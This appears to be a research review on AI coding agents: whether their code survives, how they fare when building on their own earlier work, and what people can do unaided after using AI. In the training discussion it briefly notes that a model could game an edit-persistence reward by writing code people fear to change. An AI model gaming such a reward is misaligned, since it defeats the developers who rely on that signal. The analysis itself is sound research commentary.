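Rahman and Shihab then published *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* with Mahi Begoug in November 2026. It covers 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests added to 215 projects. In a hand-checked sample, only about 36% of the changes recorded by a position-based tracker were real. A tracker that followed each line through moves and renames was correct about 99% of the time.

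The researchers ran 88 analyses, half on Devin, which works on whole tasks alone, and half on agents that people supervise to varying degrees (Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). The analyses differed in how they followed lines, which files they included and what they counted as a change. Some gave equal weight to every line, others to every pull request or block of added lines. Half compared AI code with human code across all projects, and half only within the same project.

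| Main results (22 analyses per row) | AI code lasts longer | No clear difference | AI code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across projects | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents, within projects | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, across projects | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Running many analyses can produce some differences that look clear but are due to luck. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the labels showing who wrote each pull request and repeated the analyses 500 times. Less than 1% of the shuffles produced at least as many "lasts longer" results for supervised agents as the 13 in the real data, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

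The evidence is strongest for Copilot, which wrote more of the supervised agents' code than any other tool. At any moment, a Copilot line was about 35% less likely to change than a human-written line in the same project (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.95). The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all include 1, so their code may last longer than human code, about as long, or not as long.

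If only a fifth of AI-written lines change in the months after merging, it would be surprising if more than three-quarters of the flaws that Liu and colleagues tracked disappeared in that period. Developers may fix flagged lines first, and the projects differ, but some of the flaws were probably fixed during review, before the code was merged.

### Why the result for Devin is uncertain

For Devin, the answer depends heavily on whether the analysis treats lines of code as independent. If a developer reformats a file and changes 5,000 lines at once, that is one decision, but an analysis that treats the lines as independent counts it as 5,000 pieces of evidence, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

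Researchers can account for lines in the same project changing together by *clustering* the errors by project. Clustering leaves the estimate the same but usually widens the interval around it. In the basic line-by-line comparison, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90. The interval is 0.88 to 0.91 if the lines are treated as independent, but 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering.

When lines are treated as independent, Devin's code changes sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects. Only 3 comparisons show this when the lines are clustered by project. Shuffled data produced at least 3 such results about 35% of the time, so the 3 observed results are weak evidence that Devin's code is less durable.

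A single pull request also had a large effect on Devin's result. It added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a tool for making PDF files. Those were 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and fewer than 5% of them changed. Without that pull request, Devin's hazard ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42, though neither figure is statistically significant. Giving every block of added lines equal weight raises the ratio to 1.56, which is significant even with clustering.

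Devin's code might still be less durable. When the researchers kept only pull requests they could follow for at least eight months, Devin's code changed sooner in 8 of the 22 comparisons across projects, slightly more than chance would usually produce. But they added this check after seeing their other results, and it excluded more than 60% of Devin's lines.

Comparisons within projects are fairer, but only 31 projects had both Devin's code and human code. With so few, the study could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. The 22 results of "no clear difference" therefore don't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

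### Why earlier studies disagreed

Studies by Xia and Miller, Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, Sawada and colleagues, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had reached conflicting conclusions about what happens to agents' code after merging. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applies approximate versions of the five studies' methods to the same data.

| Study | Original result | Result on the shared data | What moved the result |
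|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | AI code changes about as often as human code but needs more bug fixes | No clear difference in how often it changes | How changes are labelled: keyword rules suggest fewer bug fixes for AI code, and AI labels suggest more (neither significant) |
| Popescu and colleagues | Human code lasts longer than every agent's | True for Claude Code and Devin, but not Codex or Copilot | Comparing within projects: only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
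| Kraishan | Claude Code's and Copilot's code changes less than human code, and Codex's and Devin's about as much | Agrees on Copilot | Accounting for the project: no agent clearly differs |
| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-created files | 88% | The unit and the period change the share, but people still do most of the work |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | AI pull requests are more likely to need a follow-up fix within 30 days | No clear difference in changes of any kind | Not comparable, because the new data don't identify verified fixes |

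The abstract's claim that a single choice changed the result in all five designs is too strong. Sawada and colleagues' main conclusion held, and the re-run of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study measured a different outcome.

The choice of comparison mattered most in the studies by Popescu and colleagues and by Kraishan. Some of the apparent differences between agents probably came from the projects that used them, which vary widely. In one project, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of the human-written lines. In another, 73% of the agents' lines changed, compared with 1% of the human-written lines.

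Which files a study includes can matter even more. Some projects store copies of other people's code, or files that a program generates, and replace them whole with each update. When the researchers kept such files in the comparison across projects, the hazard ratio for supervised agents fell from 0.89 to 0.38. The ratio fell because human code seemed to change much more often, not because agents had written better code. People had added 96% of the lines in those files, mostly in one very large file.

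### Why lasting code isn't always good code

Code may last because it works well, because nobody dares to change it, or because nobody uses it. Suppose three AI-written functions are unchanged after a year, so all three count equally as surviving code. One calculates shipping costs correctly thousands of times a day. Another calculates discounts, but it is so tangled that developers work around it instead of editing it. The third exports reports in a format that customers no longer want.

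Rahman and Shihab warn against treating code's long survival as a sign of quality. They suggest that developers may avoid editing AI-written code because it has no clear human owner, but also that Devin's code changed more often because people felt less ownership of it. An explanation that fits both outcomes doesn't explain much without further evidence. The researchers didn't survey developers, and they describe the idea as untested.

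The evidence that the location of code matters is better. Lines in new files and test files tend to last longer, and the supervised agents added more of both. The November study adjusted for this and for how often each file had been edited before the merge. When it counted only changes to the code's structure, the supervised agents' code still lasted longer than human code in the same project, with a hazard ratio of 0.74. Rarely edited files don't seem to explain the whole difference. But even a frequently edited file can contain a function that survives because nobody uses or understands it.

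Early changes are just as hard to interpret. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 continued the original work or moved on to the next item in a series. Another commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic formatting check, and 111 of those changes didn't affect the code's structure. Overall, about a quarter of the commits that changed the code fixed a defect, whether the original author was a supervised agent, Devin or a person.

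This ambiguity also matters for training. Cursor uses whether edits persist as feedback, so a model could score well by writing code that people are afraid to change. Researchers could tell durable code from neglected code by checking whether it still runs in normal use, then timing developers as they make a small change to it.

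## Do AI agents do worse when they build on their own earlier code?

AI agents solve fewer tasks when they build on their own earlier code than when they build on developers' code. In the one experiment that compared the two directly, most of the loss came from mistakes left over from earlier tasks. When the agents' earlier code worked, they did about as well as when they built on developers' code. The experiment covered only short sequences of small changes.

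### Why most benchmarks can't show a later cost

Most coding benchmarks start every task from code that people wrote. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and the code from before the developers resolved it. The benchmark tests the agent's fix, then discards it and starts the next task from developers' code again. An agent could solve every task in a way that made the next change twice as hard and still score 100%. Some models are now close to that score. Vals AI, which tests AI models, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved at least 90% of the tasks at every difficulty level of SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of the benchmark.

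To measure how an agent's earlier code affects its later work, researchers need to run the same second task from both the agent's code and the developers' code. Testing the agent only on its own code is not enough. Suppose it solves 60% of the first tasks in a set of projects but only 40% of the second tasks. Its earlier changes may have made the second tasks harder, or those tasks may have been harder to begin with.

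### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It contains 100 sequences of three real changes, such as bug fixes and new features, from 50 open-source Python projects. In one set of runs, an agent makes all three changes, each on top of its own earlier work. In the other, it starts each task from code that contains the developers' versions of the preceding changes. The instructions, the model and the hidden tests are the same in both. Each task begins in a fresh session, so the agent has no memory of its work on earlier tasks.

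The researchers checked every sequence by applying the developers' changes in order and confirming that the tests for earlier changes still passed. They dropped the few tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the cause is the agent's code and not the project's history.

The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of results for the second and third tasks.

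| Result on later tasks | From developers' code | From the agent's own code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task solved | About 46% | About 40% | −5.6 points (−7.2 to −4.1) |
| New task solved and all earlier tests pass | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 points (−16.1 to −11.9) |

Agents did worse when they started from their own earlier code in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap in solving the new task grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because on the first task, where both sets of runs started from identical code, agents did slightly better in the runs that later used their own code.

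Building on its own earlier code made an agent fail more often, but when it succeeded from both starting points, it processed about the same amount of text each time.

### Failing tests or poor structure?

An agent's earlier code can hinder later work in two ways. It may contain a mistake that makes an earlier test fail, which Pan and colleagues call an *inherited test failure*. Or it may work but be poorly structured, for example because the same rule appears in five places. A team can prevent the first problem by catching mistakes before it moves on, and the second by tidying up code that already works.

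One inherited failure the researchers describe comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads *diffs* (files that list the changes between two versions of a text). The agent was Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

1. The first task was to let the library read a diff from a string of text. The developers made the string behave like an open file, which kept the line-break characters. The agent split the string into lines, which removed those characters, and the hidden tests failed.
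2. The second task was to let the library's main class accept strings directly. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used their method and passed. When it started from its own code, it reused the faulty splitting and failed.

The agent never saw the hidden tests, so it didn't know that its first attempt had failed.

To measure how much of the overall loss came from such failures, the researchers divided the later tasks by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. The success rates below count a task as successful only if the earlier tests also pass at the end.

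| Agent's starting code | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 points | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 points (−0.9 to +5.5) | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) |
| Passes them, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 points (−0.5 to +6.1) | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) |

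About two-thirds of the later tasks started from code with an inherited failure. The 1.9% success rate is low partly because nobody told the agents about these failures or asked them to make repairs. But these agents also did worse when scored only on the new task, which shows that the old mistakes interfered with the new work.

Some of these failures came from incomplete work rather than faulty code. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 26%, tests failed because names were missing or didn't match, though some of those tests may have only worked with the names the developers chose. When the researchers looked only at code that ran but gave wrong results, the share of new tasks that agents solved was still 4.4 percentage points lower.

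The last row, which leaves out tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already happened to solve, is the best test of whether poor structure matters. It shows no measurable disadvantage. Pan and colleagues say it rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but this is true only when the earlier tests must also pass. On the new task alone, a loss of up to 3.8 points is still possible. The tasks in this row were also easier, since agents starting from developers' code succeeded on them more than twice as often as on those in the first row, so the result might not apply to harder changes.

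Code that passes its tests can still cause later code to fail. In parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules, the first task was to make the code run under Python 3. The developers redefined a missing Python 2 function once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later code from the project's history used the old function elsewhere, and when it was added to the agent's version, 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed. A programmer building on the agent's version would probably have noticed that the function was missing, so this example may overstate the practical harm. Still, a training reward based on the first task's tests would have scored the narrow fix and the general one equally.

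Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of working code that predicted trouble on the next task, such as extra lines, complexity and the number of other parts it affected. They found none, but only 36 tasks succeeded when the agent started from the developers' code and failed when it started from its own working code, which is too few to detect a moderate effect.

### When requirements keep growing

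Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested agents on longer sequences. Their benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends it at each of the next two to seven. In one problem, the requirements for a code-search tool grow as follows:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
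2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code.
4. Add selection rules and automatic fixes.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the structure itself and build later versions on it. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version will have a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints.

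Besides running hidden tests, the benchmark measures *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It is based on cyclomatic complexity, or the number of paths through each function:

weight of a function = paths × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths ÷ weight of all functions

For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 16 × 10 = 160. Four functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a combined weight of 4 × (4 × 5) = 80. A program made up of these five functions has an erosion of 160 ÷ 240, or 0.67.

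Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, and it rose over time in 53% of those projects. The comparison is rough because their developers weren't solving the same problems as the agents.

Asking for cleaner code helped at the start but generally didn't stop the decline. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

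Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not on it.

| Model | Passed every test, old and new | Passed all tests of the new requirements | Passed the core tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
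| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

In the strictest column, GPT-6 Astra passes three more of the 196 checkpoints than the older GPT-5.5. That column is harsh because an agent that gets one unusual case wrong at the second checkpoint can fail every later checkpoint for the same reason.

SlopCodeBench has no runs that start from human-written code, so its results can't show how much of the drop in scores at later checkpoints comes from the agent building on its own code. The programs also get bigger and the tests accumulate, and either could lower scores.

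*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found that large tasks are hard for agents even when they start from developers' code. In each of the benchmark's 48 tasks, an agent starts with one release of an established Python project and must make the changes described in the notes for the next release. The developers edited an average of 21 files to make each set of changes. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

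To solve a SWE-EVO task, an agent must pass every relevant test. A second score, the fix rate, is the share of initially failing tests that now pass, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before. Le and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the best model, with 25% of tasks solved, but in their own results GLM-4.7 solved 39.6% and GLM-5 solved 37.5% when run in a system called SWE-agent. In OpenHands, the same two models solved only 4.2% and 8.3%, so the system around a model can greatly affect its score. These scores cover models up to early 2026. The benchmark has so few tasks that a gap of a few points between models means little.

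### Does simpler code help agents later?

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested whether structure matters by changing it, giving agents measurements of their code while they worked. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a program listed any changed function with more than six paths and prompted the agent to simplify it. In the comparison runs, agents received the same general advice about readable code at the same points, but no measurements. The study used GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

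On SlopCodeBench, the measurements removed nearly all the erosion that remained under the general advice. GPT-6 Luna's erosion fell from 0.70 to less than 0.01. Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion was already down to 0.05 with the advice alone, so there was little left to remove.

An agent can lower this score by cutting a long function into pieces without making the logic any simpler. To check for this, the researchers took each function that the program used only once and merged it back into the code that called it. This left only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion for the three models other than Haiku. But total branching had fallen by 14% to 21%, so the agents had also simplified some of the logic. Splitting can also be useful in itself. In the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs, the researchers judged that 17 had divided the code into named parts that a developer could test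 separately.

The effect on correctness is less clear. In the main comparison, agents received the complexity measurements and a list of changed lines that their own tests didn't run.

| Benchmark | Change in share of hidden tests passed (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | −1.7 points (−3.6 to +0.1) |
| Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries | +3.1 points (−0.1 to +6.3) |

Chapados and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that agents wrote simpler code without sacrificing correctness. A second analysis of the SlopCodeBench results found a small loss in correctness.

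The agents on SlopCodeBench extended their own code for up to eight checkpoints, so simpler code had some chance to help, but it did not lead them to pass more tests by the end. Chapados and colleagues suggest that the agents had little room to improve because they already passed most of the individual tests. This is compatible with the low leaderboard scores, since a single failed test fails the checkpoint.

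### Why human projects may be different

These results seem to conflict with He and colleagues' study of Cursor, where projects that became more complex went on to add less code. The different lengths of the studies may explain this. SWE-Maintain's projects had a median of only 1,744 lines of Python, and a typical change affected 17 lines in the developers' version. If poor structure lowered an agent's chance of success by half a percentage point for each earlier change, the average loss after one or two changes would be 0.75 points, too small for SWE-Maintain to detect. After 50 changes, the loss would be 25 points.

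Agents may also cope with code that hinders people. An agent can reread all of a small project before every change, while a developer relies partly on memory and may avoid a function that is hard to follow. As Chapados and colleagues point out, ideas about clean code come from human programmers, and nobody knows whether those ideas suit AI models that can take in a lot of text at once.

The length of the studies seems the more likely explanation, because people also showed no clear slowdown in Borg and colleagues' experiment, which covered a single handover. But the Cursor study wasn't randomized and counted lines added rather than successful changes, so its method may explain part of the conflict.

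Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, not by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. The advice to keep earlier tests passing is well supported, and running them after every change usually takes little effort. But the advice against relying on review goes too far for a large project that people will maintain for years. Chapados and colleagues propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests, which would compare code written with and without complexity measurements by how much effort later changes take and whether they are correct. If both people and agents made those changes, the results could also show whether people and agents need different kinds of code.

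## What can people do unaided after a short period of work with AI?

When researchers took the AI away and tested people minutes to a week later, some groups did worse than people who had worked without AI, some did about as well, and some did better. People tended to do worse if they had used AI to get through a task quickly, and better if they had been trying to learn and the AI had given them explanations or good examples. This pattern is less certain than the individual results because it comes mostly from comparing experiments that differed in many ways.

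### Where people did worse

Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half of them used a GPT-4o assistant, and they scored 4.15 points lower on average on a 27-point quiz afterwards. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the other group. But with only 26 people per group, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

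The AI didn't clearly save time either. The average times did not differ significantly, although every AI user finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, so they had practised what those questions tested. Nobody had to write code in the quiz, so it doesn't show who could have built something with Trio the next day.

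Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with GPT-5 and 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through a set of problems with or without the AI. Those who had it then lost access without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The session took about 15 minutes.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
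|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with fairer screening | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row probably overstates the harm, because the first experiment excluded more weak solvers from the control group than from the AI group. The repeat screened people beforehand, which removed similar shares of both groups (about 12% and 13%), and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions. The reading experiment also screened people beforehand, but it used a single question and had a much smaller sample.

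Part of the gap comes from people giving up, because a skipped problem counted as wrong. But in the repeat, the AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted, about 79% compared with about 83% for the control group. Wrong answers and skipped problems didn't affect anyone's pay, and people with more at stake might persist for longer.

Losing the tool abruptly could also have annoyed or distracted people. The repeat partly controlled for this by giving the control group a panel of worked solutions that disappeared when the other group lost the AI. But losing three solutions you have already seen is probably less disruptive than losing a tool that answers every question.

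The AI users may have scored lower because they had less practice, rather than because they forgot how to do fractions. The control group had just solved up to a dozen problems by hand, while many AI users had typed in answers that GPT-5 supplied.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss on a later test in a trial of GPT-4 in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without it. Another version of the tool, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, avoided much of the harm.

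### Where AI made no clear difference

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave Boston Consulting Group consultants data science tasks outside their usual skills, such as writing Python code to clean and combine two datasets. The experiment ran in March and April 2024, and 487 of the 573 consultants who began finished both of their 90-minute tasks. One group had GPT-4 and a short training session on using it. The other group's training covered Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions.

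Participants using GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher than the other group in coding, 20 higher in statistics and 17 higher in prediction, on a scale based on the performance of professional data scientists. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, including how to filter rows in Python and the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the GPT-4 users did better on these questions. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

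The GPT-4 users produced much better work and did about as well on the questions as people who had spent hours looking things up, so the help did not measurably reduce what they knew. But five questions could miss a small difference, and because nobody answered similar questions beforehand, we can't tell whether either group learned anything.

The 2026 board-game study *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* also found a large gain that disappeared without the tool. Its main comparison used puzzles from the final stages of Othello, a game in which players try to end with the most discs on a 64-square board. A chat assistant based on GPT-5.5 helped 111 people with one puzzle, while another 100 people played it alone. Everyone then played two related puzzles without help.

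| Average discs at the end | With AI in the first puzzle | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzle | 27.3 | 21.5 | +5.7 |
| Later puzzles, alone | — | — | +0.25 (−0.58 to +1.09) |

The interval for the later puzzles makes it unlikely that a single assisted puzzle caused a large gain or loss. The AI group had to send the assistant at least five messages, so the result may not apply to people who would have asked it only once or twice.

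*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested 124 people on puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five logical clues. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved. For a 20-minute middle stage, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without a helper or with one, losing either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request depending on their group. The helper, which wasn't a language model, always revealed the correct position of one object per request.

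Everyone was tested without the helper before and after the middle stage. Between the two tests, people who had no helper in the middle stage improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the expensive helper and 1.32 for those with the cheap one. This suggests that easier access to help slows learning, but the evidence is weak. Even if the cheap helper had no effect, chance alone could produce a shortfall this large in nearly one experiment in ten.

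Accuracy in the last stage was about the same in all three groups, but people who had used the cheap helper were slower, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 seconds for those who had no helper. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would not have shown this difference.

### Where people did better

Contractor and Reyes tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly assigned some rooms to allow AI and gave students there a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. About two-thirds of those students used it. Everyone took a test without AI at the end of the session and another about a week later.

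| Unaided test | Average without AI | Gain from AI access | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 56.3% correct | +6.7 percentage points | 0.27 |
| About a week later | 49.5% correct | +5.1 percentage points | 0.27 |

A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average student ahead of about 61% of the group without AI. Measured in percentage points, about 76% of the gain remained after a week, but the gain in standard deviations stayed the same because scores on the later test were less spread out. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the benefit shrank.

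Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. Students in the AI rooms were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain about a third of the gain. It can't directly explain the gain a week later.

Grading only the students' first essays would have missed an improvement that appeared a week later. AI access had little clear effect on quality while students had the tool. But when they later wrote a new essay on the same topic unaided, those who had used the AI rooms scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for style and clarity and 0.26 higher for relevance. Their overall grades were 0.20 higher, but this was not statistically significant.

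The other clear benefit was in writing cover letters. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of good professional writing, such as using fewer words. They then randomly assigned participants to rewrite a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the same principles, rewrite it alone, or skip the practice. Afterwards, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

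People who had practised with AI wrote letters that scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those of people who had practised alone. The next day, the gap was 0.41. Yet the AI group had put in less effort, spending slightly less time on the practice letter and pressing about a quarter as many keys.

The second-day data are a little unclear. Lira and colleagues report that 87% of participants came back, but their chart of the results covers only 1,294 people, or 58%. They report similar dropout in every group, which makes a serious bias less likely.

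In a further experiment with 2,997 people, practice with the AI tool led to better unaided letters than searching Google for examples and tips, by 0.46 standard deviations. It also led to better letters than personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, by 0.20 standard deviations. But when other people chose which applicants they would interview, letters from the AI and editor groups did equally well.

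### What people were trying to do

One reason for the conflicting results may be that some experiments rewarded finishing a task, while others asked people to learn.

| Study | Goal or incentive | When the unaided test took place | Effect of AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish as fast as possible, for a flat fee | Straight after the task | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fractions experiment | Solve problems, with no effect on pay | Straight after the task | −0.20 |
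| Contractor and Reyes | Learn a topic, with a chance of prizes for good scores | Same session and a week later | +0.27 both times |
| Lira and colleagues | Practise principles from a lesson | Same session and a day later | +0.38 and +0.41 |

A student who expects a test has more reason than someone in a hurry to ask for and read an explanation of code that already works. The Middlebury students spent about 33 minutes on their work whether or not they had AI, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and used the time this freed to learn through more reading and searching.

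In ordinary coursework, many students would probably stop early instead. Contractor and Reyes also make this point, and warn that their results don't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. Similarly, a manager who introduces AI to shorten a task may also remove the time in which employees would have learned from doing it.

The experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation needs to be tested separately. Researchers could give everyone the same assistant and task, tell a randomly chosen half to finish quickly and the other half to prepare for a test, and then test everyone without AI.

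### Delegation and explanation

How people use AI also seems to matter. In three of the experiments, people who asked AI for explanations or hints did better once they worked without it than people who had used it mainly to produce answers, text or code.

| Unaided result | Delegation use | Explanation use |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin: quiz score | 39% (4 people) | 65% (7 people) |
| Liu and colleagues: fraction problems solved | 65% (189 people) | 76% (82 people) |
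| Contractor and Reyes: gain in test score after a week | +0.19 standard deviations (not significant) | +0.29 standard deviations (borderline) |

None of these comparisons is randomized, and the difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. The Middlebury students who mostly had AI do the work still learned, at least at first. On the day of the session, they scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than students without access.

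The fractions experiment shows how much people's choices can distort such comparisons. About 12% of people with access to GPT-5 said they never used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems. The control group, without access, solved 77%. Both groups worked alone, so the AI's help can't explain the difference. The people who didn't use the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though their scores on three easy problems beforehand were not significantly different from everyone else's.

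A fairer benchmark takes this into account. Random assignment means that the control group should also contain about 12% who would have ignored the AI. If they too solved 89% of the problems, the remaining 88% of the control group must have averaged about 75%:

(77% − 0.12 × 89%) ÷ 0.88 ≈ 75%

People who asked for hints solved 76%, close to this benchmark, while those who asked for answers solved 65%. This suggests that hints did little harm and direct answers did more. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways, which the calculation can't correct for.

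In the board-game study, players who often asked the assistant for the next move did better with it (a correlation of +0.38) but worse alone (−0.22). Players who often explained their thinking to it did no better with it, but did better alone (+0.36).

One player opened with "Where?!" and then typed "now?" four times, and the assistant named a move each time. The player narrowly won the assisted puzzle with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another player proposed moves and gave reasons, which revealed that the player didn't know discs could be captured diagonally. The assistant corrected the mistake. That player finished the assisted puzzle with 41 discs and averaged 36 alone, tied for the best unaided score in the study.

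Explaining a plan lets the assistant correct it, but people who already think carefully about the board may also be more likely to explain their plans. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for how well people judged their first move and how skilled they said they were. However, those measures barely predicted unaided scores even among people who never had AI, so they are poor controls for ability.

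In a separate test, the researchers rewrote real messages and sent them to the assistant again. When they turned a message into a direct request for the next move, the assistant was more likely to name one. They didn't measure whether asking differently helps people play better later.

The best evidence that the kind of help matters comes from the Turkish schools, where the researchers, not the students, decided whether GPT-4 gave solutions or hints. The logic-puzzle experiment also randomized the price of help, which is close to randomizing reliance. After accounting for initial ability, the number of requests did not predict how much people improved. The share of time they spent working alone before asking only just predicted it, and people chose that share themselves. This fits the idea that trying a problem before asking for help protects learning, which an experiment could test by making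 the assistant wait a minute before it answers.

### When a finished answer can teach

Delegation doesn't always prevent learning. In another of Lira and colleagues' experiments, people who only looked at a letter the AI had improved did as well on the later test as people who had practised with the tool. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning not cheating*, calls the findings an existence proof, meaning that they show AI can help people learn but not how often it does.

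Some answers reveal more than others about how to reach them. Someone who asks AI for the answer to 5/6 − 1/3, one of the fraction problems, gets 1/2 and learns nothing about finding a common denominator. But people can compare an improved cover letter with the clumsy original, see which sentences the AI cut and where it added a list, and do the same next time.

Code may fall in between. A working program shows which commands to use, but not the errors a programmer would have run into while writing it. Two of Shen and Tamkin's developers had the AI generate code and then asked questions until they understood it. They averaged 86% on the quiz, the highest for any way of using the AI, but two people are far too few to show that this method works.

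If good examples explain the benefit, the quality of the AI's output matters for learning as well as for the task. Lira and colleagues had the AI tool rewrite the letters the professional editors had worked on, and graders rated the AI's versions much higher. A tool that produced bland or incorrect letters would give people worse examples to imitate. The consultants in Wiles and colleagues' experiment faced a related problem, because GPT-4 could not solve any of their tasks by itself.

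### What the tests and comparisons measured

Graders scored the cover letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, so the grading probably favoured people who copied the tool's style. The difference was smaller when judges were asked only whom they would interview. They chose letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. The benefit may be smaller still for a different kind of writing, such as a report that weighs conflicting evidence.

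The comparison group matters just as much. People who practised cover letters alone got no feedback, and the next day they did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. Practice with AI was therefore compared with practice that taught almost nothing. In the fractions experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, so people without AI could learn from their mistakes. The two papers' results may differ partly because practising alone was more useful in the fractions experiments.

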